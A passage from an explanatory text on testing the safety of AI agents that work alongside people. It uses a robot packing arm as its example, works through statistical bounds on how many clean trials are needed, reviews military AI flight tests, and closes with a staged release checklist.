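| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning agent | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The scales clearly separate good partners from bad ones, but the low scores in the bottom row apply to one agent that had learned Hanabi by playing only with the rule-based agent, a method known to produce agents that do badly with anyone else. Before participants answered the questions, the researchers told them whether each partner had been a person or a machine, which may have raised the human partner's ratings.

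People rated their own contribution almost the same whoever their partner was. After a near miss at the bench, asking the packer to rate her own contribution is therefore unlikely to reveal that the team is working badly.

Attig and colleagues have not yet linked their scales to task performance or error rates, and they recommend that future studies do so. Until then, a high rating can't replace a safety measurement. A packer may prefer a robot arm that works fast and close to her hands to a slower one that stays farther away. Ratings are still useful for safety because they can give early warning of underuse or overreliance.

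### How many clean games are enough

Suppose the chance of a harmful event in one game is p, and games are independent. The chance of n games without such an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

In the trial of Cross-Environment Co-Play, 73 people each played one game with the new agent. Even if none of these games had contained a harmful event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of games with one would be 4.0%, or one game in 25. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 games without a harmful event.

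A single harmful event raises the requirement to about 4,700 games. A good agent can also fail by bad luck. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, the chance of 3,000 clean games is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 74%,

so about one time in four the trial will contain at least one event.

#### Games with the same person

Having 30 people play 100 games each is a weaker test than having 3,000 people play one game each, because people differ and a person who works safely with the arm once will probably do so again. Suppose that 1% of packers reach across the bench in a way that leads to a collision in one game out of five, and the others never collide. The average rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 collisions per game, twice the limit.

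With 3,000 packers who play one game each, the chance of seeing no collision is 0.998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%, so the designer will almost certainly discover the problem. With 30 packers who play 100 games each, the designer can discover it only if at least one of the risky packers takes part. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and in that case the designer would see 3,000 games without a collision and wrongly conclude that the arm meets the limit.

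Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of games per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two games with the same person. In this example ρ is about 0.2, so the 3,000 games are worth only about 145 independent ones.

People also learn. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to participants adapting. A hundred games with one packer include only one in which she is new to the arm. The 2025 study left out the first of the four games with each agent. A safety trial should report first games separately.

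All 3,000 games also have to use the same version of the agent, because an update can introduce new errors.

#### Getting more from each trial

If every new packer needs an hour for consent, instructions and one session, testing with 3,000 packers takes 375 eight-hour days. Knott and colleagues tried to measure robustness by pairing agents with real people, but found that differences between individuals hid the signal unless the sample was very large, so they wrote scripted tests.

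Staged dangers can reduce the number of trials. Suppose that a carton hides the packer's hand in 2% of reaches. The designer can hide a padded dummy hand behind a carton and run the arm 150 times. If it never makes contact, the bound for hidden reaches is about 2%, and the bound on harm from this cause is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 per reach,

or 1 in 2,500. The designer would need about 7,500 ordinary reaches for the same bound. The shortcut works only if the 2% is accurate and the dummy moves like a real hand, and it says nothing about other causes of injury.

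### Supervised use, and the example of military aviation

In supervised use, the agent does its real job while a person stands ready to take over. This exposes it to late orders, tired packers and habits that form over months, which no laboratory trial can reproduce. But each successful takeover may hide a failure, so the designer should not count a shift with twelve takeovers as safe just because nobody was hurt. The designer should replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it, and count the likely injuries.

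Military aviation provides a prominent example of introducing AI agents in stages. Under its Air Combat Evolution programme, the US defence research agency DARPA planned to test algorithms first in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft, and finally on full-scale aircraft such as the F-16.

The AlphaDogfight Trials prepared for that programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) recounts how eight organisations built agents for simulated one-on-one dogfights. In August 2020 the winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot 5–0, with the pilot on the ground in a virtual reality headset. DeMay and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, trained their own most advanced practice opponents by reinforcement learning with self-play, but they don't specify how Heron trained its agent. They also note that the leading agents had perfect information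 about the state of the fight, which is unrealistic.

The pilot in this contest was the agent's opponent, and a dogfight between two aircraft is close to a zero-sum game. The result is therefore evidence of the agent's flying skill, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent would behave with a pilot on its own side.

DARPA's programme later used the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, for in-air dogfights between AI and human pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that an AI agent flew the same aircraft through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet during eight flights in April 2026. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. In a parallel programme, engineers tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. These rules have the same purpose as the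 safety filter at the bench, but Ryan gives no figures for how often they intervened or failed.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16 under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can change between AI and human control with a switch. DARPA describes this as a safe environment for experiments. The switch helps only if the pilot notices the danger and is ready to take over in time, and DARPA has not reported how often pilots used it. DARPA will next use the aircraft to test several agents under the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. The announcement doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

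In the exercise closest to human-machine teaming, a pilot in an F-22 sent commands to an uncrewed MQ-20, according to Air Force Times, which cites a company release of February 2026. The MQ-20 flew to waypoints, patrolled, and carried out a simulated attack on airborne threats. It used its own sensors to make some decisions, while the pilot kept command.

| Flights or trials | People in the aircraft | Agent trained by reinforcement learning? | Safety data in these accounts |
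|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | None, simulation only | Yes for the laboratory's own advanced opponents, not stated for the winner | None |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | None, though a parallel programme tested safety rules |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | A pilot who can switch the agent off | Not stated | None |
| F-22 and MQ-20, reported February 2026 | A pilot in the F-22, nobody in the MQ-20 | Not stated | None |

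The order of these tests and the decision to keep a pilot aboard while changing the software are both reasonable. But outsiders can't tell from these accounts how safe the agents are. Even if all 27 intercepts passed without a dangerous event, which Ryan doesn't claim, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one would be 10.5% per intercept. That bound assumes the intercepts were independent, and they probably weren't, because they took place in only eight flights.

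### A release checklist

CRUSER calls the assessment of autonomous systems' safety an open problem in basic research, so no checklist can certify a team as safe. A checklist can still stop a designer from moving to a more dangerous test before finishing the safer ones. The checklist below is a proposal for the packing arm. It is based on the weaknesses of each kind of test and assumes the designer has already written separate limits for injury, harm to bystanders and late orders.

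| Stage | Evidence required before the next stage | Signs that should send the design back |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play | Scores and safety costs with other training runs, other methods and hand-written partners | The arm does well only with its own kind, or keeps misreading the same signal: change the training |
| Human proxies | Safety cost within the limit for each type of packer, using recordings of people whose data did not go into training | One type exceeds the limit, or the policy predicts recorded people poorly: improve the partner models |
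| Scripted hard cases | No avoidable contact in any version of any test, including hidden hands, sensor failures and blocked paths | Contact that happens again on repetition, or a rising score with a falling pass rate: change the policy or the filter |
| Trials with people | Enough different people for the stated limit, with first sessions, near misses, takeovers and ratings reported separately | Any injury, a near miss that nobody can explain, or packers who cannot predict the arm's exceptions: stop and find the cause |
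| Supervised use | A log of every takeover and filter correction, a replay of each takeover, and measured times for packers to become ready | Dangers that develop faster than packers can respond, or fewer takeovers without fewer near misses: return to simulation |
| Wider use | The same software version, bench layout and range of packers as in the tests | An update, a new layout or a change in the workforce: repeat the hard cases and a supervised period |
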